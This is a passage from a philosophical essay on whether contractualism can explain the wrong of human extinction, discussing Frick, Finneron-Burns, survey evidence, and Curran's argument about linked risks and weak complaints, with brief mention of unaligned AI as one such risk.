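Their treatment of the neighbours suggests that the complaint is weak when judged by sacrifice. Giving a million dollars is a large sacrifice for almost anyone, yet they think a strong desire for a new kitchen may be enough to justify diverting the gift. Most people have far stronger reasons for deciding for themselves whether to have children.

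The complaint also fails to outweigh a duty to save a life. Suppose a librarian died rescuing the only copy of a great poem from a fire. Years later, the manuscript and a stranger are both on a sinking boat, and you can save only one of them. You should save the stranger, although this makes the librarian's sacrifice much less worthwhile. The same would be true if the boat held a thousand manuscripts and a different person had died for each. The enormous number of the dead therefore doesn't help them, because each has a complaint too weak to compete with a complaint against dying, even under partial aggregation.

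Parfit imagines a treatment that gives everyone a thousand years of life but no children, which raises a problem for Kaczmarek and Beard. Someone who refuses the treatment gives up more than nine hundred years of life, while a volunteer who died at twenty gave up perhaps sixty. If the dead can't require a greater sacrifice than they made, none of them can require anyone to refuse the treatment, and humanity may end without wronging them.

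The complaints of the living hardly change with the length of the future that extinction cuts off. The complaints of the dead would change with it if a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, because a billion more years of good lives should make our forebears' sacrifices far more worthwhile than a thousand more would. But the volunteer gave up the same sixty years in either case, so the additional strength of his complaint would come entirely from how much good the future would have contained. That is an impersonal reason, and attributing it to a dead soldier doesn't make it his own. It is more natural to think that his complaint levels off, as Michael's does after Jeff has had several good decades. If so, it can't reflect the size of the future any better than a living person's can.

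The dead could still make a difference when the living have almost nothing at stake. Suppose the last people on Earth are content to have no successors, but with an afternoon's work could leave behind stored embryos and reliable machines to raise the children. If they don't bother, nobody alive has any complaint. The dead might have one, and an afternoon's work is very little to set against it. But the dead have this complaint only if we can owe it to our benefactors to create more people who would benefit from their sacrifices, and the case of childless Jeff suggests that we don't.

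## Whether humanity's own value counts when no one complains

When everyone alive agrees to let humanity die out, it is hard to find anyone, living, dead or merely possible, with a strong complaint. Someone who still objects may need a reason that doesn't depend on any individual's complaint. Johann Frick defends one in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), arguing that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. He rejects the explanation that humanity should go on because more happy people would then exist.

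### Making people happy and making happy people

Frick defends the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised this idea by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Frick therefore denies that each happy life makes the world slightly better, which is the premise of the argument that the trillions of lives that may still come would make it enormously better.

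The intuition can sound odd, because if happiness is good, more of it ought to be better. On Frick's view, our reasons to make someone's life go well depend on that person existing. He compares them to reasons for keeping promises. If you have promised to water a neighbour's plants, you have a reason to water them, but you have no reason to make more promises just so that you can keep them. The comparison works for miserable lives too, since you have a reason not to make a promise you know you will break.

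The philosopher John Broome found a problem with fitting the intuition into a ranking of outcomes. Here is a small version, in which higher numbers mean better lives and any life above zero is worth living.

| Outcome | Otto | Nell |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

B differs from A only in containing Nell, so if neutrality is right, B isn't worse than A. C seems better than B, since Nell gains three points and Otto loses only one. So C isn't worse than A either. If it were, B would also be worse than A, because B is worse than C. But going from A to C adds Nell and harms Otto, so if adding Nell is neutral, the harm to Otto should make C worse than A. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it seems to cancel out Otto's loss.

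Frick thinks the intuition survives this objection, and a contractualist has a separate reason not to worry about it. In choosing between A and C, she asks who can complain. Otto can complain about C because it leaves him worse off, but Nell can't complain about A if possible people have no complaints. So the contractualist can object to C on Otto's behalf without deciding whether C is the worse outcome.

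Even someone who rejects neutrality may doubt that extinction is bad only because of the happiness it prevents. According to Queen's University's description of his paper, Owen Clifton points out that losing a utopian future seems terrible, but losing a dystopian one doesn't. Yet a dystopia could contain more total happiness, for instance if it had far more people, each with a life barely worth living.

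### Wanting a valuable thing to last

For Frick, something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, regardless of its use to anyone. He thinks humanity has final value because of its capacities, including complex language, responsiveness to moral reasons, a sense of history and the ability to make and appreciate art.

1. Humanity has final value.
2. Part of responding properly to something with final value is wanting it to last.
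3. So we have reason to want humanity to last, and to help it do so.

This resembles Scheffler's reasons of valuation, but it doesn't depend on what people already care about, so it applies even to a thorough egoist. It also applies if everyone takes Parfit's thousand-year treatment, because humanity's value doesn't disappear when people stop caring about it.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) raised two doubts about reasoning of this kind. If we want there to be white rhinos in a thousand years because white rhinos are valuable, it seems we should also want more of them now, but hardly anyone who cares about rhinos wants as many as possible. And if it would be a pity for jazz to die out in the next century, perhaps we should also regret that nobody played it in the sixteenth, though few jazz lovers do. Lenman concludes that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when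 humanity ends.

Frick replies to the first doubt that we can respond to a thing's value by cherishing, protecting or savouring it, and that these responses "do not commit one to wanting to have more instances of it". A similar answer works for jazz. A father who wants his daughter to have a long life needn't wish she had been born ten years sooner. Wanting something to last is an attitude to a thing we already have, and it doesn't require us to think any period is worse for lacking it.

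This seems right, and it gives Frick a reason to preserve humanity that can be stronger when more of its future is at stake, which the complaints of the living and the dead don't provide. Someone who loves a cathedral would rather it stood for another thousand years than for another hundred. But Frick doesn't show how much stronger the reason becomes. The cathedral lover probably doesn't think that ten times as many years would be ten times as good, and without something like that, we can't recover Parfit's view that the loss of a billion years is far worse than the deaths of nearly everyone alive.

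Frick adds that our reason is to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". This gives him a better answer to Clifton's dystopia than the utilitarian has, since he can say that a future in which everyone is wretched isn't worth preserving, however many people it contains.

### What has to survive

In *‘Humanity’*, which came after her paper on extinction, Finneron-Burns argues that Frick's reply to the rhino problem relies on an ambiguity. "Humanity" can mean human beings, taken together, or something over and above them. Only human beings can increase in number, since people on separate planets would still make up one humanity. So when Frick says that valuing a thing doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it, he seems to be talking about humans. But if valuing humans gives us no reason to create more of them, we can fully respect their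 value and still let them die out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion.

She illustrates the problem with the Great Sphinx of Giza. We can want the Sphinx to last without wanting anyone to build another. Humanity is more like a forest, because its members die. Keeping a forest going requires planting new trees, though not other forests.

The comparison with a forest helps Frick more than it hurts him. He can say that the forest itself has final value and that we need enough new trees to keep it going, but not as many as the soil will hold. Similarly, someone who values rhinos as a species has reason to want enough of them for the species to survive, which may be more than there are now but is far fewer than there could be. Finneron-Burns asks how many trees make a forest and how many people make a humanity. There is probably no exact answer, but we don't need one to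 want to save a forest.

Her examples raise the harder question of what we would be trying to save. In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. The species hasn't died out yet, but she doubts that people who work to prevent extinction would take much comfort in the survival of a few happy people.

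In *The Stupid Virus*, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. Billions of members of *Homo sapiens* live on, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. In *Hell on Earth*, everyone keeps all their abilities but leads a wretched life. Frick himself imagines a series of generations who each start from scratch, unaware that anyone came before them. He says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be lost, even though the species survived.

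If human abilities are what matter, something other than humans might have them too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. On definitions like these, humanity could outlive the last human as conscious machines or as human minds copied onto computers. Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction to free up resources for them.

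Finneron-Burns wants to avoid this conclusion, so she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases and also if machines replace us, even machines that can do everything we can. She says it would then be no better for intelligent life to continue than for us simply to go extinct. Taken strictly, the definition also seems to mean that humanity would end if our descendants slowly evolved into another species, although she presumes most people who study these risks would see little to regret in that.

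To explain why the bodies matter, she suggests borrowing a distinction from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it can matter *to us* that our own kind does, because we feel kinship with them. This is a sensible explanation, but it changes the kind of reason involved, since final value was supposed to be independent of anyone's attachments. If part of humanity's importance comes from our feeling of kinship, that part is closer to Scheffler's love of humanity, and it would carry no weight with a last generation who had stopped feeling that kinship.

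### How people judge the step to extinction

Frick expects his readers to recognize humanity as valuable in this way. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber didn't test his argument, but their experiments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* give some idea of whether people think extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths. They adapted Parfit's three outcomes, leaving out the nuclear war and replacing "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% of people to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible.

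The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of the outcomes. The table covers only participants who ranked no catastrophe best and total loss worst, and shows the share of them who thought the second step, to extinction, was bigger than the first.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
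| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe sterilizes 80% or 100% of people | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die; reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| People die; survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Besides the British public, the researchers surveyed 855 members of the American public, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited the last group through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media, so it is unsurprising that most of them sided with Parfit.

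Without any prompting, most members of the public judged the outcomes much as they would if they were counting deaths. They were nearly twice as likely to see the second step as bigger when the victims were zebras. Schubert, Caviola and Faber chose zebras because losing them would have little effect on people, and they think participants feel less for individual zebras and so pay more attention to the species. If they are right, many people see the end of a species as a loss beyond the individual deaths, but thinking about billions of human deaths distracts them from it. It would be strange to think zebras are worth preserving as a species but not humans.

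The sterilization result is less secure in the American sample than in the British one. Among Americans, the difference from the first version just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), so we can't be confident that removing the early deaths makes them more likely to see the end of humanity as the greater loss.

The utopia version had the largest effect, but the reason is unclear. Participants read about a future without wars, crime or depression, and also read that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever. They may have been moved by the happiness of future people, by the loss of culture, or by the end of something they valued for its own sake. The effect of the reminder is also hard to interpret, because some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers had in mind.

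Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each of two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. Among the reasons offered for thinking it bad, people most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a failure in our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Finneron-Burns would accept only the last of these as a contractualist complaint. So the impersonal reason seems to be common, though the survey can't show that it is sound.

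### From value to complaint

Even if Frick is right that humanity has final value, Scanlon's ban on impersonal reasons prevents anyone from rejecting a principle just because it puts that value at risk. Scanlon does allow such values to matter in two other ways.

One possibility is that letting humanity die out from sheer indifference is a fault contractualism doesn't cover, like not caring about developing one's talents. A contractualist could then call the people who take Parfit's treatment shallow, or blind to something important, while accepting that they wrong nobody.

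Humanity's value can also count within contractualism. As Munoz-Dardé puts it, Scanlon's theory rules out *direct* appeal to impersonal values. It allows indirect appeal, because people have reason to want to live by the values they hold. Suppose Leila gives her evenings and a good part of her salary to a network that watches for asteroids, because she believes humanity should last. She could object on her own behalf to a principle that forbade anyone to spend money on the distant future while others were in need, because it would prevent her from living in a way she rightly thinks worthwhile. This is a personal reason to reject the principle, even though the value she wants to serve is impersonal.

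But the complaint mostly protects Leila's freedom to act on her values, and gives her much less protection when other people ignore them. If her neighbours refuse to fund the telescopes, she can still watch the sky herself. The mere fact that others don't share her values can't be a serious burden on her, or a devout person could object to a principle that allowed the rest of us to work on the Sabbath. If humanity dies out despite her efforts, she has the same complaint as a cancer researcher whose work fails, which is much weaker than a complaint about dying.

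Perhaps Leila's complaint is stronger than the researcher's because her cause is so much greater. Suppose Piotr is just as devoted to assembling the world's largest collection of matchboxes. If complaints depend only on how much a project matters to someone's life, Leila's is no stronger than his, which is hard to believe. Scanlon can reasonably say that people have more reason to want room for worthwhile projects than for trivial ones. But Leila's complaint is still about what happens to her, and she stands to lose the chance to spend her life well. A novelist would lose much the same if a censor stopped her from writing a great novel. If we say that Leila's complaint is a million times stronger than the novelist's because humanity's future is worth a million novels, we have reintroduced impersonal value and counted it as part of her complaint.

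So on the indirect route, some people have a moderately strong complaint. But nobody has one when everyone has chosen the end of humanity and is content with the choice, which is the case where Frick's reason was most needed.

### Against a person in need

If humanity's value can't support a strong complaint within contractualism, it might still outweigh one as a value outside the theory. This is difficult on Scanlon's view, because he holds that what we owe to each other normally takes priority over other values. He defends this priority partly by arguing that it requires us to give up little. Principles that nobody could reasonably reject already leave room for friendship, art, science and other things we have good reason to pursue. People could reasonably reject, for example, a duty to help strangers that left no time for anything else.

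This is persuasive about Leila's evenings, but less so when someone must die for her to have the room she needs. Suppose an illness has made everyone on Earth infertile. One freezer of embryos survives, and Leila is driving it to a clinic where a few volunteers will carry and raise the children. The volunteers are acting out of duty, and everyone else has accepted being the last generation. On the way, she passes a man trapped in a burning car. She can pull him out safely, but the freezer's battery will run down while she does it, and humanity will end when the people now alive die.

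The man can object to any principle that lets Leila drive on, because he would die. The objections on the other side are Leila's wasted effort and the mild disappointment of a few volunteers, so contractualism requires her to stop. If she were carrying the only copy of a symphony, almost everyone would agree that she should stop. But when she is carrying the embryos, many people will think that she may drive on, and some will think that she must.

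Anyone who thinks humanity's survival outweighs one man's life has to give up Scanlon's priority in at least this case. Parfit suggested this when he described a version of the theory on which an act could be wrong in the contractualist sense but still justified. If humanity's survival outweighs one life, though, it may also outweigh a thousand or a million, and we can't tell from Frick's argument whether it does. The argument shows that there is a reason to preserve humanity, but there is the same kind of reason to preserve a cathedral, and that reason doesn't outweigh even one life.

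Finneron-Burns notices the same difficulty on a larger scale. If climate change threatens our survival, cutting emissions might help humanity last longer while making its members worse off. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could outweigh their suffering. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues that every view that gives humanity a value of its own will conflict with the welfare of future lives, and can't plausibly resolve those conflicts. For instance, if we had to choose between preserving human beings and making way for much happier creatures, someone who valued both humanity and welfare would need to say how much happiness humanity was worth. The paper relies instead on the welfare of future lives alone. This avoids the conflict, but a contractualist can't turn that welfare into a complaint either, and Frick would say that relying on it ignores neutrality.

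Public opinion doesn't settle the matter. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues for society to prioritize, preventing extinction came sixth on average, well behind healthcare and poverty, and ahead only of transport and car crashes. In a separate sample, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority, but without comparing it with anything else. The ranking also reflects how likely people think extinction is. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at about 5%, and said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing it should come first.

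In another experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Asking this first lowered the median answer to the same question about extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it made no significant difference to how people ranked extinction against other issues. One explanation is that participants think we owe more to people who are suffering now. Coleman and colleagues mention this possibility but say they didn't examine it closely.

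Leila's case avoids the question of likelihood, since she knows what will happen either way. But it concerns only letting someone die. Suppose instead that the man lies injured across a narrow road and she can reach the clinic in time only by running him over. Far fewer people would tell her to keep driving, though humanity has as much to lose. So if humanity's value can override what we owe to an individual, it is more likely to override a duty to rescue him than a duty not to kill him.

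## How uncertainty weakens complaints against extinction

Leila knows that humanity will die out if she stops her car, but people who work to prevent extinction can at best make a catastrophe somewhat less likely, and it might never have happened anyway. The Oxford philosopher Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that this uncertainty leaves each person with only a very weak complaint, however many people have one.

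Curran challenges longtermists, who argue that because a vast number of people may live after us, even a tiny chance of helping them can do more expected good than anything we could do for people today. She accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that it gives contractualists a duty to act on it. She thinks that in many cases, contractualists should say it would be *wrong* to spend money on the far future when it could help someone now. Moreno, in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, also concludes that people who firmly refuse to add up complaints probably can't support strongly longtermist conclusions.

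Curran grants that future people have the same sort of complaints about their well-being as we do, which sets the non-identity problem aside. She also holds the size of the future population fixed, so that nobody's existence depends on what we do. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on whether people who would never be born can complain. It applies equally to someone a catastrophe would kill in 2300 and someone it would kill next year. An extinction can't leave the population fixed, so her cases are strictly about mass death. But if only the people killed have complaints, a contractualist needs to consider only mass death.

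### Two ways to measure a complaint

Pairwise comparison requires us to know how strong each person's complaint is. When we don't know what will happen, we can measure that strength in two ways.

An *ex ante* complaint is about a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Its strength is the difference between how well off we should expect her to be with a policy and without it. An *ex post* complaint starts from the harm someone would suffer in a possible outcome, whoever that person turns out to be. We then scale the complaint by how much the policy changes the probability of that harm. If a vaccine would lower the chance that somebody dies from 60% to zero, the ex post complaint against withholding it is 60% as strong as a complaint about certain death.

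Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, shows how ex ante and ex post views can weigh complaints differently. Suppose we have five doses of a medicine. Bernard will almost certainly die of a disease unless he gets all five. We could instead use one dose to vaccinate each of five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease. Ex ante, Bernard has by far the strongest complaint, because each of the others faces only a 20% risk. Ex post, one person dies whichever option we choose, so the complaints are equal.

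Another of Curran's cases raises a problem for each method. One person in a group of a million will die of a disease, and nobody can tell who. A pill would save that person, but everyone would have to take it, and it causes nausea. Suppose the nausea is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, everyone has a complaint against being given the pill and nobody has one against going without it. Ex post, somebody will die if we withhold the pill, and a million bouts of nausea can't outweigh that. It seems wrong to let a person die just because we don't know who she is, but it is also odd to impose a treatment that is expected to leave every patient worse off. Contractualists disagree about which method to use, so Curran tries to show that efforts to prevent catastrophes are hard to justify on either.

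### Arthur and the hundred million

Curran's main example is Chancy Treatment. A hundred million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and we can be 99.999% confident that an expensive treatment would cure him. We can afford to treat the group or Arthur, but not both.

A risk of 0.005% is one in 20,000, so we should expect the pill to prevent 5,000 deaths. But ex ante, Arthur's complaint is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. A contractualist who compares prospects one person at a time has to treat Arthur. *If contractualism then AMF*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses similar reasoning to argue for helping the world's poorest people.

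The ex post verdict depends on how the risks are related. Suppose first that they are independent, so that one person's falling ill doesn't affect the chance that anyone else will. The number of deaths without the pill then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 71, so it will almost certainly be between 4,700 and 5,300. We don't know who these people are, but ex post they have roughly 5,000 complaints about as strong as Arthur's. The greater number of complaints breaks the tie, so we should give the group the pill.

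Now suppose that the risks are linked. Each person still has a 0.005% risk of death, but either all hundred million will die or none will. The expected number of deaths is still 5,000, yet there is no outcome in which exactly 5,000 people die. Instead, a hundred million people have a complaint about death, and we have to discount each complaint by 99.995%.

To show the difference, the table lists in order the people who might die, and discounts each person's complaint by the chance that the deaths would not reach their place in the list. A complaint about certain death counts as 100%.

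| Complaint | Independent risks | Linked risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1st person to die | Almost 100% | 0.005% |
| 4,800th | Over 99% | 0.005% |
| 5,000th | About 50% | 0.005% |
| 5,200th | Under 1% | 0.005% |
| 100,000,000th | Almost 0% | 0.005% |
| Sum of all complaints | 5,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths |

Both columns have the same sum, so someone who adds up complaints sees no difference between the two versions. A contractualist who can't add them up sees thousands of strong complaints in one version and none in the linked version, so she has to treat Arthur in the linked version. Measuring complaints ex post instead of ex ante doesn't change this, because "whoever would die" is everyone in the group.

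So a certain loss of 5,000 people can create a much stronger objection than a one-in-20,000 chance of losing a hundred million, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Curran thinks this is less strange than it sounds, because an expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what will happen. For the one-in-20,000 chance it is a poor guide, since we can be almost sure that nobody will die.

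### Why unaligned AI is a linked risk

Curran groups unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, with asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change because one event would decide what happens to everybody. An asteroid either hits the Earth or misses it. Similarly, she says, AI either "goes rogue" or doesn't, and if it kills one person this way, it will probably kill a great many.

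She is right about extinction, since an event that kills only some people isn't an extinction. But some dangers on her list can kill people without causing extinction. Climate change kills people in many separate floods and heatwaves, so a large enough cut in emissions would almost certainly save someone. AI could also cause several smaller disasters, and a project that reliably prevented them could have strong ex post complaints in its favour. Those complaints would be a reason to prevent the smaller disasters, though, and wouldn't strengthen anyone's complaint about extinction.

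Linked risks can still produce strong complaints. If an asteroid were certain to hit next year, and we were certain to succeed if we tried to deflect it, everyone alive would have a full complaint against our doing nothing. The complaints in Chancy Treatment are weak because the risks are linked *and* the pill lowers each of them only slightly.

Critics object that some catastrophes are quite likely. Curran (2025) replies in *Longtermism and aggregation* that the relevant factor is how much we can reduce a risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is 50% and we can lower it only to 49.995%, each complaint is as weak as in Chancy Treatment. She thinks we can usually make only a tiny difference because we have so little control over the far future, but she allows that people who are likely to be very badly off might have somewhat stronger complaints.

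Curran also allows for exceptions, such as leaving money in a trust for later generations. Speeding up progress might be another, since spending on research, health and literacy may help our successors fairly reliably. But each person may gain too little to compete with someone who needs help now. If we brought all of humanity's progress forward by five years, most people's lives might be only slightly better.

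Our lack of control over the far future explains well why we can do little about a catastrophe in the year 10,000, but it applies less well to one that might happen in twenty years. Someone trying to prevent the nearer catastrophe doesn't have to predict anything about distant centuries. Her own contribution may still make only a tiny difference, but that could be because she is one of thousands of people working on the problem. The strength of the complaints may then depend on whether we assess her work alone or everyone's together.

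### Refusing to discount

A contractualist could avoid Curran's conclusion by not discounting ex post complaints. Each of the hundred million would then have a full complaint about death, equal to Arthur's, and the contractualist would favour the pill because they outnumber him, even if the risks were linked.

Almost everything we do carries some risk of killing somebody, which is a problem if we don't discount complaints for the improbability of harm. Curran imagines a new flight path that would save a great many travellers time but bring planes over an island where one person lives, with a tiny chance that one will crash on him. Without discounting, he has a full complaint about death, which is far stronger than any traveller's complaint about a longer flight. The planes would therefore have to go round, a conclusion few people would accept.

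Discounting also helps with a puzzle that Nick Bostrom calls Pascal's Mugging. A stranger promises you an enormous benefit in return for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the benefit is large enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. As Curran notes, an ex post contractualist can keep the wallet, because she discounts the complaints against keeping it almost to nothing.

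Some philosophers nevertheless understand ex post contractualism as a view without discounting. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, does so but still denies that equal expected losses always deserve equal treatment. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. If you pull the trigger and the box turns out to be empty, you have endangered a real person for the sake of nobody, and that person could reasonably reject what you did.

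The people alive today are like the person in front of the revolver, since we know they exist and are unsure only about what will happen to them. People in the year 3000 are more like the person in the box, because there may not be any. Curran removes the uncertainty about whether future people will exist by assuming a fixed population. Without that assumption, Zameska's reasoning seems to favour Arthur over the people of the year 3000 but not over his contemporaries.

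### A city under a volcano

If Curran's argument counts against preventing extinction, it also seems to count against much of what governments do to keep people safe. Curran raises this objection with a case called Natural Disaster. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An expensive engineering project would protect the city. In another city, Donald will die of an illness unless he gets an expensive treatment, and we can't afford both.

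The project would prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation, but the residents will either all die or all live. Under both the ex ante and ex post methods, each resident's complaint is therefore only 0.05% as strong as a complaint about certain death, so a contractualist has to save Donald. Most of us think a government should be allowed to protect the city, and Curran agrees that her argument has a serious problem if it forbids this. She offers two replies, both relying on the ex post method.

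#### Judging whole programmes

She first replies that we should assess a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of one project. She compares a single project to giving up the chance to save someone's life in exchange for a lottery ticket that would save 100,000 people if it won, but almost certainly won't. A programme is like giving up many such chances for tickets in many lotteries. With enough tickets, we can expect at least one to win, so the complaints in favour of the programme become nearly as strong as complaints about certain death.

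But we may need a lot of tickets. Curran says the chance of success rises as the number of lotteries approaches the number of tickets in each. If the two numbers are equal and large, the chance that at least one ticket wins is only about 63%. Reaching 95% takes roughly three times as many lotteries. For volcanoes as unlikely to erupt as the one in her example, that means protecting about 6,000 cities of ten million people, far more than exist. A more realistic programme would also cover floods and earthquakes, which are much more common.

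Curran doesn't think this reply helps with extinction. If each project lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one in 20,000, we would need about 60,000 independent projects to be 95% sure that one of them had made the difference. Many actual projects may lower the risk by far less.

Curran admits two weaknesses in the reply. One is that it helps only when a programme is almost certain to save lives. If a flood defence programme had a 70% chance of saving a city, most people would think it well worth considering. But a complaint about death discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's complaint, so on the strict view his still prevails. She suggests that contractualists could either accept this limit, since they can at least justify the programmes that would be most absurd to reject, or allow some complaints to be added up.

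The other weakness is that a useless project can pass the test by being included in a good programme. Suppose a country's flood defences are almost certain to save 100,000 people, and an official adds an expensive shrine to the river god. The enlarged programme is just as likely to save 100,000 people, so it still passes, even though the money for the shrine could have saved Donald.

Asking what each project adds would exclude the shrine, which adds nothing, but it would also eliminate the whole programme. A single volcano project adds only a 0.05% chance of saving anyone, so we would drop it, and then drop the others one by one for the same reason.

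Contractualists have a better answer, because Scanlon's test is about principles that people in general would follow. If everyone followed a principle of skipping useless projects, nobody would lose anything. But if everyone followed a principle of skipping any project that is unlikely to save lives by itself, there would be no disaster prevention, and people would almost certainly die. People can therefore reasonably reject the second principle but not the first. This seems to solve the problem of the shrine. It also gives contractualists a reason to consider the combined effect of many small contributions when the danger is extinction.

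#### Why the chance of success is low

Curran's second reply concerns single projects. An evacuation plan has a low chance of saving lives because the volcano probably won't erupt, but if it does erupt, the plan will work. The same is true of earthquake-resistant buildings. She thinks projects aimed at the far future have a low chance of success because we don't know how to make a difference, even to a catastrophe that is likely to happen.

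The longer we wait, the more likely it is that the volcano will erupt and the plan will save people, so eventually we can expect to have saved someone. But waiting longer doesn't make us more confident in a project that may not work at all.

However, this only helps if the protection lasts until the disaster happens. If the 0.05% is an annual risk, it takes about 6,000 years for the chance of an eruption to reach 95%, and no evacuation plan will still be in use then. The reply is more convincing for earthquake-resistant buildings in a city that has a serious earthquake every few decades.

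It also draws the line in a different place than Curran first did. She groups asteroids with the catastrophes we can do little about. But a reliable, well-maintained way to deflect asteroids would resemble earthquake-resistant building, which is unlikely to be needed in any one year but likely to work when it is. Curran accepts that ex post contractualists can favour some long-term projects of this kind, though she calls the result "peculiar". AI is a harder case for them because we have no method of preventing an AI catastrophe that we can trust as engineers trust a well-designed building.

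Neither reply helps someone who measures complaints ex ante. However many cities a programme protects, it improves each resident's prospects only slightly, whereas helping Donald saves his life. Curran concedes that an ex ante contractualist can do little for people in the far future, and that some readers will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

### Adding up weak complaints

Partial aggregation seems to offer a solution, since it lets us add up weaker complaints that are close enough in strength to the stronger one. Curran calls such complaints *relevant*. A complaint about quadriplegia seems relevant to one about death, because many people think we should save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death. If the complaints of the hundred million are relevant to Arthur's, they add up to 5,000 deaths and easily outweigh his, even when the risks are linked. If they are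 irrelevant, they don't count against his at all.

In her working paper, Curran argues that complaints based on tiny risks are irrelevant. She thinks two familiar objections to aggregation apply to them. First, no single person suffers the total of many people's small losses. Similarly, a hundred million people may each be slightly safer, but nobody experiences the sum of those improvements. Second, it is disrespectful to someone facing death to weigh trivial complaints against hers.

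The first reason applies too widely to identify which complaints are relevant. Nobody suffers the total of ten people's quadriplegia either, but defenders of partial aggregation are still willing to add those complaints up. The second reason doesn't settle the question alone, because we still need to know when a risk is small enough that mentioning it would be disrespectful.

Curran has a more useful test, based on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. We may give our own interests some extra weight, so nobody has to die to save a stranger, but we can't refuse to save a stranger's life to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve uses the limits of this permission to decide which complaints are relevant. Under Curran's version, which she calls the Sacrifice Test, your complaint about a harm is relevant to someone else's complaint about a greater harm only if you would be allowed to let her suffer the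 greater harm to avoid suffering the smaller one yourself.

She applies it to Harry, who sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, with no one else there to help. Visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that a car will kill him as he crosses. Most people would say that he has to cross. If so, a complaint about a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a complaint about a large one, and we can't add up the complaints of the hundred million against Arthur's.

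For ex post complaints, Curran returns to the difference between independent and linked risks. She describes a donor who can either pay for treatment that will save ten patients or fund AI safety research that has a one in two million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill a hundred million people. If the risks were independent, the donor could tell the patients that saving them would mean letting about fifty other people die. With linked risks, he can't say this, because he is almost certain that no one else would die because he saved them. Curran therefore thinks it would be disrespectful to let the patients die for the sake of the research. She thinks the Sacrifice Test confirms this, since you couldn't refuse to save someone's life just to avoid adding one in two million to your own risk of dying in a catastrophe.

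The philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that we could ask whether the undiscounted harms are relevant to each other before we discount them. Death is obviously relevant to death, so we could add up the complaints about an AI catastrophe. Curran replies with the flight path example again. If we judge relevance before discounting, the islander's complaint about death makes every complaint about a longer flight irrelevant, and we could never impose the slightest risk of death for the sake of convenience. This is a strong reply, at least if we have to use the same order in every case.

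However, the Sacrifice Test excludes only complaints about risks that we would have to run for someone else. Suppose one in twenty people who cross the road in front of Harry is killed. It would be heroic of him to cross, but few of us would say he has to. So a complaint about a 5% risk of death passes the test, even when the competing complaint is about certain death. Curran states the test as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't prove that a complaint is relevant. But on Voorhoeve's view, the limit of what we may do for ourselves is also the limit of relevance, so the 5% risk should count.

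Now suppose that a worldwide programme could lower the chance of extinction this century by five percentage points. If we assess each donation separately, every complaint is tiny and Curran's argument succeeds. But if we assess the whole programme, each of the eight billion people alive has a complaint 5% as strong as a complaint about certain death. If these complaints are relevant, together they are as strong as 400 million complaints about certain death, and far outweigh Arthur's. Measuring them ex ante or ex post makes no difference, because in an extinction everyone faces the same risk.

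Curran could object that the programme would probably make no difference, so we still couldn't tell Arthur that we expected to save anyone by letting him die. But she suggests that partial aggregation could justify a disaster programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, so she doesn't require certainty. She would need to explain why a 70% chance is enough and a 5% chance isn't, and the Sacrifice Test doesn't set a threshold between them. A contractualist who refuses to add up complaints at all avoids this problem but must save Arthur even if the programme would lower the chance of extinction by fifty percentage points.

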